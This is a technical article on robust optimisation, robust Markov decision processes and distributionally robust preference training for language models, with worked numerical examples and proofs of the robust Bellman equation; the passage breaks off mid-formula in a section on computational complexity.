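# Robust optimisation in language-model alignment and Markov decision processes

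## Worst-case optimisation, Markov decision processes and preference training

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation in which the decision-maker defines a set of possible conditions and picks the decision with the best worst-case result across them. Researchers apply it to Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions taken in sequence, when they do not know exactly how the world responds to each action. More recently they have applied it to the alignment of large language models, the stage of training that brings a model's answers closer to what people want. There, the uncertainty may be about the prompts users will send, the labels that record which of two answers a person preferred, the reward computed from those labels, or the mix of people the model serves.

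Optimising as if the best available estimate were exact tends to end in disappointment, because optimisation favours whichever option the estimate happens to overstate, so the errors do not cancel out. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists the names that different fields have for this problem, including the optimizer's curse and overfitting. Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, averages over a probability distribution, but it requires knowing that distribution. In 1973 Soyster proposed dropping the distribution and keeping only a set of possible values, an idea that drew little attention until the late 1990s. Scarf had taken a middle course in 1958, in a study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

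### The max-min problem

Write $\pi$ for a decision, $P$ for the uncertain model of the world, and $R(\pi,P)$ for the result, where larger is better. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum gives each decision's result under the least favourable model in $\mathcal P$, and the outer maximum selects the decision with the best such result. The set $\mathcal P$ is called the uncertainty set or, in some papers, the ambiguity set, and the value of the whole expression is the robust value. Textbooks often describe this as a game in which the decision-maker commits first and an opponent called Nature then picks $P$.

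In practice an analyst usually starts from a single best estimate $\hat P$, the nominal model, and admits every model within some distance of it:

$$\mathcal P=\{P : D(P,\hat P)\le\rho\}.$$

The number $\rho$ is the radius. At $\rho=0$ only the nominal model is left, and the problem becomes ordinary optimisation. When the uncertain object is a probability distribution and $R$ is an expected value, the problem is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

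Four choices of $D$ recur. For two distributions over a finite set of outcomes $z$:

- Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event: $\max_B |P(B)-\hat P(B)|$.
- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under $P$, of the log of the probability ratio: $\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}$.
- The chi-squared divergence is the average, under $\hat P$, of the squared departure of that ratio from one: $\sum_z \hat P(z)\left(\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}-1\right)^2$.
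- The Wasserstein distance (of order one) is the least cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other: $\min_\gamma \sum_{z,z'}\gamma(z,z')\,d(z,z')$, where $d$ measures how far apart two outcomes are and $\gamma$ ranges over the joint distributions whose marginals are $P$ and $\hat P$.

The choice of divergence or distance determines which distributions the worst case can be drawn from. The KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite whenever $P$ gives any probability to an outcome that $\hat P$ rules out. A KL set around a dataset therefore contains only reweightings of the examples already in it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises both divergences for this restriction, because it excludes many relevant distributions. A Wasserstein set can include distributions that give probability to unobserved outcomes, provided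 those outcomes are close to observed ones. As its radius grows, the set comes to contain every distribution on the possible outcomes, and, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes, the problem then becomes classical robust optimisation over single outcomes.

### A worked example

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate of $p$ is 0.6, but the analyst is confident only that $p$ lies between 0.45 and 0.75.

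The nominal choice is the risky action, because its estimated expected payoff of 0.6 exceeds the safe action's 0.5. The robust choice is the safe action, because it yields 0.5 whatever $p$ is, while the risky action's expected payoff could be as low as 0.45. The robust value is therefore 0.5. Compared with the risky action, the safe action's expected payoff is 0.1 lower if the estimate is correct, 0.25 lower if $p$ is 0.75, and 0.05 higher if $p$ is 0.45.

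The interval from 0.45 to 0.75 is a total-variation set of radius 0.15 around the estimate. It is also a Wasserstein set of radius 0.15, if the distance between the two payoffs is 1, and a chi-squared set of radius about 0.094. A KL set is not symmetric around the estimate, so one just large enough to include 0.45 extends only to about 0.744 on the high side. The risky action has the better worst case when the total-variation radius is below 0.1, and the safe action does when it is above 0.1.

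The example also shows why it matters that the set contains distributions rather than outcomes. If the analyst had guarded against the worst single outcome, the risky action would have scored 0 and lost to the safe one, even with a known 99 per cent chance of success. Kuhn and colleagues say that researchers moved from robust to distributionally robust problems to avoid this kind of excessive caution.

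### The coverage guarantee

A worst-case rule is only as good as the set behind it, and a short theorem makes the dependence exact. Suppose that the data come from a fixed true model $P^0$, and that the analyst builds $\mathcal P$ from the data. Different data would have given a different set, so $\mathcal P$ is random, and so are the robust policy $\pi^*$ and the robust value $z^*$. Then

$$\Pr\big[R(\pi^*,P^0)\ge z^*\big]\ \ge\ \Pr\big[P^0\in\mathcal P\big].$$

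In words, the robust policy attains at least its robust value on the true model with probability no lower than the probability that the set contains the true model. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets this as an exercise, and the proof takes two steps. First, if $P^0$ is in $\mathcal P$, then $P^0$ is one of the models over which the inner minimum runs, so

$$R(\pi^*,P^0)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi^*,P)\ =\ z^*.$$

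Second, the event on the left of the theorem therefore happens whenever the event on the right does, and its probability cannot be smaller.

The argument does not depend on the form of $R$ or on the distance. If the safe payoff in the example were 0.4, the robust choice would be the risky action, with a robust value of 0.45. If the analyst's intervals contain the true $p$ in 95 per cent of datasets, then in at least 95 per cent of datasets the chosen action's true expected payoff is no lower than the robust value computed from that dataset.

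The guarantee is a lower bound on the expected result, so individual outcomes can still fall below it. The robust policy can also do worse than the nominal one on the true model, as it does in the original example whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5. A larger radius makes the uncertainty set more likely to contain the true model but lowers the bound. Analysts usually manage this trade-off by shrinking the radius as observations accumulate.

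Later sections use the term "coverage" for the condition that $\mathcal P$ contains the true model $P^0$. This condition presupposes that a true model exists, which is a mild assumption for a machine's failure rate. But when members of a population disagree, there may be no single preference for $P^0$ to represent. The probabilities on both sides of the inequality would then be meaningless, because $P^0$ appears in both.

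### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) involves many decisions, rather than the one in the example, and each decision affects the situation the decision-maker faces next. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state. The full table of these probabilities is called the transition kernel. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on anything earlier.

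A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a state. Its discounted return is

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops after any given step.

Let $v(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can secure from state $s$. With a known kernel, these values are the only solution of the Bellman equation

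$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The best return from a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted best return from the next state, averaged over possible next states, under the best action. To solve the equation, one can start with any guess for $v$, substitute it into the right-hand side, use the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. An optimal policy then takes an action that attains the maximum in each state, without needing memory or randomisation.

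Grand-Clément uses a small example that resembles the gamble above. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, while the other action swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If the chosen action reaches the good state with probability $q$, the return from the start is $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an estimate of $p=0.6$, the first action has the higher estimated return, about 2.84. If $p$ is really 0.45, a policy based on that estimate chooses the worse action on every visit to the start, and its return is about 2.13 instead of about 2.61 for the second action.

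In larger problems, the return depends on products of many entries of the transition kernel, so it is hard to predict how a policy optimised for the estimated kernel will perform under a slightly different one. Robust MDPs define an uncertainty set around the estimated kernel and replace the average in the Bellman equation with the worst case over that set. This replacement works only for some uncertainty sets.

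### Training on preferences

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given all the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the model is a policy. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus, and then fine-tune it on example answers. After that they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on RLHF.

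RLHF begins with comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. To turn such marks into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has an unknown scalar reward $r^*(x,y)$ and

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The formula follows if the labeller perceives each reward with independent, Gumbel-distributed noise and picks the response whose reward looks higher. This is a strong assumption because it places all responses to a prompt on one scale.

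A reward model $r_\phi$, usually a neural network with parameters $\phi$, then learns from the comparisons by minimising

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Only differences enter the loss, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. The data can settle the rewards at best up to that constant.

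Finally the developers optimise the policy against the learned reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was before preference training, and the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, keeps the trained policy from straying far from it. The problem has an exact solution:

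$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy is indifferent between two responses and the reward model puts one of them ahead by 1. At $\beta=1$ the trained policy picks that response 73 per cent of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ more than 99.99 per cent. If the reward model had the order wrong, the policy would pick the worse response just as often, so a small $\beta$ makes errors in the reward expensive.

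Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. Solve the last equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Then put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels, which is fortunate, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

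$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising the loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. The derivation still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

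The KL divergence is used here in two ways that are easy to confuse. RLHF and DPO use it to penalise movement of the policy away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It can also define an uncertainty set, where $\rho$ is the maximum divergence allowed between the true distribution and the nominal one.

### Where the uncertainty sits in a language model

Writing a response token by token is an MDP. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) spell out the correspondence in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token appended. The episode ends with a special end-of-text token or at a maximum length. In the usual set-up, as in *Hista and Numca* (2026), the only reward comes at the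 end and the discount factor is 1, which causes no problem because every response is finite.

The transition kernel of this MDP is therefore known and deterministic. The only randomness comes from sampling tokens from the policy, which the developers control. An uncertainty set around the kernel would contain only the kernel itself, so robust MDP methods for uncertain transitions have no use here. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeeUPO* that if the whole response counts as one action, the single-turn task reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision per prompt and no later steps to plan for.

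The uncertainty has to be elsewhere, and the way a preference dataset comes about shows where. Xu and colleagues write the probability of one record (a prompt $x$, two responses and a label $c$ for the winner) as a product:

$$P^o(x,y_1,y_2,c)=\mu(x)\;\pi^o(y_1\mid x)\;\pi^o(y_2\mid x)\;\Pr(c\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

The developers know $\pi^o$ because their own model produced the responses. They do not know whether future users will send prompts with the frequencies $\mu$, or whether those users would choose as the labellers did. If most labellers favour one kind of answer and most later users favour another, a model trained the ordinary way serves the later users badly. The recorded labels may also be wrong because labellers were tired or lacked expertise. In addition, the reward model is estimated from finite data, and optimisation favours responses whose reward it overestimates. The main alternative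 to a learned reward in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is one that a program computes by checking the answer. This avoids the doubts about labels but is available only for tasks where a program can check the answer.

Transitions become uncertain again when a model uses tools or acts over several turns. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) has the model write tokens as before until it closes a turn. The system then runs the tool call, such as a request for a web page, and appends the result to the state. The model did not write this result and cannot be certain of it in advance. *CAPO* (2026) therefore treats each complete action, rather than each token, as one step of the MDP, and the environment draws an observation at random after each action. Hu and colleagues note that, at this coarser scale, a task over several turns is a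 standard MDP with real transitions between states.

What a model sees next can be uncertain even in a deterministic environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses text adventure games in which the same command in the same situation always has the same effect, but the model sees only a partial description of the situation. For example, it learns that it is in front of a garden only after typing "go south". Hidden states and random transitions are modelled differently, but in both cases developers have to estimate what the model will see next because they cannot specify it in advance.

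## Planning with uncertain transition probabilities

A machine earns 1 in every period that its owner runs it. Its probability of surviving a period of running, estimated from past records, is 0.9, and once it breaks it earns nothing more. The owner can instead spend the period on maintenance, which earns 0.5 and carries no risk of failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, always running has the value $v$ that solves $v=1+0.9\times 0.9\,v$, or about 5.26. Always maintaining is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$, so the nominal choice is to run.

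Now suppose there are few records, and the survival probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0. Running is then worth between 3.57 and 10, while maintaining is still worth 5, so the robust choice is to maintain. This case is easy because only one number is uncertain, whereas in a larger MDP every entry of the transition kernel may be uncertain.

Satia and Lave studied Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. Most later work builds on methods that Iyengar and, concurrently, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed in 2005. These methods apply to uncertainty sets in which the adversary can choose the worst case separately for each pair of state and action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory in 2013 to sets in which the choices only have to be separate for each state.

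### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Both conditions say that the uncertainty set is a Cartesian product, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. A set $\mathcal P$ of kernels is (s,a)-rectangular if

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{sa},$$

where $\mathcal P_{sa}$ is a set of distributions over the next state. One can pick any member of $\mathcal P_{sa}$ for each pair, put the picks together, and the resulting kernel belongs to $\mathcal P$. The set is s-rectangular if

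$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_{s},$$

where each member of $\mathcal P_s$ lists the next-state distributions of all the actions in state $s$ together. Actions in the same state may then depend on one another, but different states may not. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three uncertain probabilities, two for actions $a$ and $b$ in one state and one for an action in another state. If each can independently take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the probability for $b$ must be twice the probability for $a$, the set is only s-rectangular. If the probability in the second state must also equal the one for $a$, the set is not rectangular.

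Uncertainty sets built around an estimate are rectangular when each state, or each state-action pair, has its own radius. A single limit on the total error across the transition table would link the states, so the set would not be rectangular. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) defend the stronger assumption, a separate radius for each state-action pair, on the grounds that analysts commonly estimate each pair's probabilities from that pair's own samples. But this assumption lets every estimate take its worst case at the same time, a drawback the next section discusses along with non-rectangular sets.

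### The adversary's own decision problem

Once the decision-maker fixes a stationary policy $\pi$, which depends only on the current state, the adversary must find the kernel in $\mathcal P$ that gives $\pi$ its lowest return. If $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular, this problem is itself an MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP.

The adversary's decision process has the same states as the original. In state $s$, the adversary's actions are the members of $\mathcal P_s$. When it picks a member $P(\cdot\mid s,\cdot)$, it receives the negative of the decision-maker's expected reward for that period, and the process moves to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)$. A stationary deterministic policy for the adversary chooses one member of $\mathcal P_s in every state. Because $\mathcal P$ is the product of the sets $\mathcal P_s$, these policies correspond exactly to the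 kernels in $\mathcal P$. Without rectangularity, the adversary could make choices that are each allowed in their own state but together form a kernel outside $\mathcal P$.

Everything that holds for ordinary MDPs now carries over. The worst-case return of $\pi$ from each state is the only solution of

$$v^\pi(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\pi(s')\big).$$

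A single kernel attains the minimum from every starting state, just as an ordinary MDP has one policy that is optimal from every starting state. When the owner always runs the machine, the adversary's only meaningful choice is the survival probability while the machine works, and it picks 0.8. The equation becomes $v=1+0.72\,v$, so $v\approx 3.57$.

### The robust Bellman equation

To find the best policy, the decision-maker maximises over the action probabilities in each state before the adversary minimises:

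$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. Under (s,a)-rectangularity it becomes simpler. Each term of the sum over actions then involves its own distribution, so the adversary can minimise the terms one by one. What remains is a weighted average of fixed numbers, and the largest weighted average puts all the weight on the largest number:

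$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

Write $Tv$ for the right-hand side of either equation, as a function of the guess $v$. Let $v$ and $w$ be two guesses that differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed policy and a fixed kernel, the right-hand side averages the guess over next states and multiplies it by $\gamma$. Averaging cannot widen the largest gap, so the two results differ by at most $\gamma d$. This bound is the same for every kernel, so the minimum over kernels also moves by at most $\gamma d$, and by the same reasoning so does the maximum over policies. Hence

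$$\max_s|Tv(s)-Tw(s)|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|,$$

and $T$ is a contraction. A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point, $v^*$. Putting $w=v^*$ into the inequality shows that each application of $T$ cuts the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$. After $t$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^t$ times what it was at the start. Robust value iteration therefore has the same convergence guarantee as ordinary value iteration, although each round takes more work.

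We now show that $v^*$ is the highest worst-case return any stationary policy can achieve. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that attains the maximum in every state when $v^*$ is on the right-hand side. Then $v^*$ also solves the worst-case equation for $\pi^*$, so it is the worst-case return of $\pi^*$. For any other stationary policy $\pi$ with worst-case return $v^\pi$, applying $T$ to $v^\pi$ cannot lower it in any state, because the maximum in $T$ is over all action probabilities, including those of $\pi$. Applying $T$ repeatedly therefore never lowers it, and the result converges to $v^*$, so $v^\pi\le v^*$ in every state.

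The contraction argument did not use rectangularity, so the equation still has a single solution when the set is not rectangular. However, $T$ lets the adversary combine rows from different kernels, so the equation is the same as for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the right robust value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the convex hull of the set is s-rectangular. For convex and compact sets, rectangularity is also necessary if every choice of rewards and discount factor is to have a policy that is optimal from every start. Some other sets remain tractable in special cases, such as when rewards do not depend on the next state.

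### Solving the machine problem by hand

In the machine example the broken state is worth 0, so the only unknown is the value of the working machine. Each round of robust value iteration computes

$$v_{t+1}=\max\{\,1+0.72\,v_t,\ \ 0.5+0.9\,v_t\,\},$$

where the first term is for running at the worst survival probability and the second is for maintaining. Starting from $v_0=0$:

| Iteration | Run | Maintain | New value | Distance from 5 |
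|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 4.000 |
| 2 | 1.720 | 1.400 | 1.720 | 3.280 |
| 3 | 2.238 | 2.048 | 2.238 | 2.762 |
| 4 | 2.612 | 2.515 | 2.612 | 2.388 |
| 5 | 2.880 | 2.850 | 2.880 | 2.120 |
| 6 | 3.074 | 3.092 | 3.092 | 1.908 |
| 7 | 3.226 | 3.283 | 3.283 | 1.717 |

The greedy action switches to maintaining at the sixth iteration, because the two terms are equal at $v_t=0.5/0.18\approx 2.78$ and the fifth iteration is the first to produce a value above that. The value after $t$ iterations is the best guaranteed return when $t$ periods remain, so with five or fewer periods left, maintaining protects too little future income to be worthwhile.

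From the seventh iteration on, the distance from 5 is multiplied by exactly 0.9 at each iteration, the slowest rate the contraction bound permits. The error first falls below 0.01 at iteration 56, whereas the general bound, $5\times 0.9^t$, guarantees this only from iteration 59. In practice $v^*$ is unknown, so one needs another way to decide when to stop. If an iteration changes no state's value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the values before that iteration are within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$. The policy often becomes correct long before the values are accurate. Here it is correct from the sixth iteration on, when the estimated value is still almost 2 too low.

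Robust policy iteration instead computes the exact worst-case value of the current policy, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Suppose it starts with the policy of always running, whose worst-case value is 3.57. Using that value, maintaining for one period scores $0.5+0.9\times3.57=3.71$, so the algorithm switches to maintaining. The new policy is worth 5. Running now scores $1+0.72\times5=4.6$, which is less than 5, so the algorithm stops. It needed only two evaluations, but each required solving the adversary's MDP, which takes much more computation than a single round of value iteration when there are many states.

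A small amount of uncertainty changes the decision in this example. Running is worth at least 5 only if the survival probability is at least $8/9\approx0.889$, so an interval of plus or minus 0.012 around the estimate of 0.9 is enough to make maintenance the robust choice. An owner who maintains the machine gives up about 0.26 if the estimate was correct, and 5 if the machine never fails.

### Which policies suffice

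For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the second form of the equation implies that in each state some action attains the maximum, so a stationary deterministic policy is optimal, as in an ordinary MDP. For s-rectangular sets, a stationary policy still suffices if the set is convex and compact, but it may have to randomise.

Grand-Clément's example, in which the two actions reach the good state with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, shows why. Let $p$ lie between 0.45 and 0.75. Both actions depend on the same $p$, so the set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. In the worst case the first action reaches the good state with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.25. A fair coin toss between them reaches it with probability

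$$\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is. At a discount factor of 0.9 the guaranteed return is 2.37 for the coin toss and 2.13 for the better of the two actions. Any value of $p$ that hurts one action helps the other, so mixing them removes the uncertainty.

If the adversary could choose a different $p$ for each action, it would use 0.45 against the first and 0.75 against the second, and the coin toss would reach the good state with probability only 0.35. The first action would then be best, with its guarantee of 2.13. Treating the two probabilities as unrelated therefore lowers the guarantee by about a tenth. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, give this as a reason to prefer s-rectangular sets, which are less conservative and typically lead to policies that perform better, for example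 when the analyst estimates the set from data.

The benefit of randomising also depends on what the adversary can see. Suilen and colleagues point out that the usual theory of s-rectangular sets assumes the adversary does not observe the action just taken, an assumption many papers leave unstated. An adversary that saw the result of the coin toss could pick $p$ accordingly, and the guarantee would fall back to 2.13.

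Grand-Clément shows that a policy needs to randomise over at most $\dim \mathcal P_s + 1$ actions in state $s$. Here a single parameter varies, so two actions are enough.

The decision-maker commits first in the robust problem, so one might expect the adversary to profit from moving second. For convex, compact s-rectangular sets it does not:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_\pi R(\pi,P).$$

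The standard minimax theorems do not apply directly, because the return need not be concave in the policy or convex in the kernel. But for fixed next-state values, the expression inside a single state's Bellman equation is linear in the action probabilities and in the transition probabilities. One can exchange the minimum and the maximum in that expression, state by state. In the example, the adversary's best commitment is $p=0.5$, which makes the two actions equally good. Checking only the endpoints of the interval for $p$ would miss it. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the exchange works without convexity because, given the next-state values, the worst distribution for each state-action pair is the same under every policy.

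Convexity does matter for other s-rectangular sets. Suppose $p$ can only be 0 or 1. The coin toss still guarantees 2.37, and no stationary policy guarantees more. A policy with memory can guarantee about 4.29 by tossing the coin on the first visit, learning from the result which action leads to the good state, and taking that action from then on. If the set also contained $p=0.5$, the first visit would reveal nothing useful under that kernel, because neither action would be better.

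### An adversary that changes the kernel over time

So far the adversary has had to choose one kernel and keep it, which Suilen and colleagues call static uncertainty. Under dynamic uncertainty, the adversary may choose again on every visit to a state. For example, uncertainty about a machine's failure rate is static if the rate is fixed but unknown, and dynamic if the rate changes with the weather.

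In the solvable cases, the distinction does not change the robust value. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) state that neither side gains from history-dependent choices when the sets are (s,a)-rectangular, a result they credit to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui. The same holds for convex, compact s-rectangular sets. Against a stationary policy, an adversary that varies the kernel is using a policy with memory in its own MDP, where memory brings no advantage, so the robust policy keeps its guarantee. The decision-maker cannot guarantee more by using memory either, because the adversary can always play the fixed kernel from the minimax equation.

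When $p$ must be 0 or 1, it does matter whether the adversary can choose $p$ again on each visit. The policy with memory relied on $p$ staying the same. If $p$ can change, what the policy learns on the first visit is no use later, and the best guarantee drops from 4.29 to 2.37.

### Finding the worst distribution

Each round of value iteration must solve the inner minimisation, once for every state-action pair in the (s,a)-rectangular case. Let $\hat p$ be the estimated distribution over next states, and let $z(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$ be the value of moving to $s'$. The adversary minimises $\sum_{s'}p(s')z(s')$ over the distributions $p$ within the radius around $\hat p$, and how it does so depends on the distance measure.

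In an $L_1$ set, the absolute changes in probability can sum to at most $\delta$. Any probability that moves counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the adversary can move at most $\delta/2$. It does the most harm by moving probability from the next state with the highest $z$ to the one with the lowest. If the highest state runs out of probability, the adversary continues with the second highest.

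An $L_\infty$ set lets each entry change by at most $\delta$. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues describe a method by Behzadian and co-authors that sorts the next states by $z$ and places one pointer at each end. The method moves probability from the high end to the low end until one of the two entries reaches its limit (or 0 or 1), then advances that entry's pointer, and stops when the pointers meet. With $n$ next states, this takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps, mostly for sorting.

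A KL set has no corners to move towards, and the adversary changes all the probabilities smoothly. Attaching a multiplier $\lambda>0$ to the constraint $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\rho$ gives

$$p(s')\ \propto\ \hat p(s')\,e^{-z(s')/\lambda},\qquad \min_p\sum_{s'}p(s')z(s')=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')e^{-z(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

The only unknown left is $\lambda$, regardless of the number of next states, and it can be found by bisection. A smaller $\lambda$ shifts more probability towards the bad states, and the search ends when the divergence equals $\rho$. If $\rho$ is large enough to allow it, the solution puts all the probability on the worst next state that has positive probability under $\hat p$. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, except that the exponent there has a plus sign because the policy is optimised for high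 rewards.

Take four next states worth 10, 6, 4 and 0, with estimated probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Uncertainty set | Worst distribution | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 6.60 |
| $L_1$, radius 0.2 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 5.60 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 0.1 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 5.40 |
| KL, radius 0.05 | 0.28, 0.30, 0.24, 0.18 | 5.56 |

Both the $L_1$ and the $L_\infty$ set let the adversary move 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst. This move uses up the full $L_1$ radius, but the $L_\infty$ set also lets the adversary shift probability from the second state to the third. The machine example has only two possible next states, so the interval from 0.8 to 1.0 is both an $L_1$ set of radius 0.2 and an $L_\infty$ set of radius 0.1.

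An s-rectangular set with a shared budget needs one step more. Ho and colleagues treat sets in which the deviations of all the actions in a state may add up to at most $\kappa$:

$$\sum_a d_a(p_{sa},\hat p_{sa})\le\kappa.$$

The max-min problem at each state reduces to a small number of simpler projection problems. After the minimax exchange, the adversary seeks the lowest $\theta$ for which it can keep every action's expected value at or below $\theta$. For a trial $\theta$, one solves a projection problem for each action to find the smallest deviation that lowers its expected value to that level. If these deviations sum to at most $\kappa$, the adversary can achieve $\theta$ and one tries a lower value; otherwise, one tries a higher value.

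### How hard exact solution is

Value iteration approximates the robust value to any accuracy, and several papers from 2026 address how to compute it exactly. The goal is a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on the number of digits in the probabilities and rewards. Ye found such an algorithm for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor in 2011, and Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick extended the result to turn-based stochastic games in 2013.

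A robust MDP resembles such a game, but Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues explain that the result does not transfer directly to $L_\infty$ sets, contrary to a 2021 claim by Behzadian and co-authors. The known reduction gives the adversary one action for every corner of its uncertainty set, and an $L_\infty$ set can have exponentially many corners. Asadi and colleagues instead analyse the probability that each policy change moves between next states, and prove that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for (s,a)-rectangular $L_\infty$ sets when the discount factor is fixed.

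Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues then split the problem in two. For any compact (s,a)-rectangular set with $n$ states and $m$ actions, policy iteration needs at most on the order of

$$nm\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma}$$

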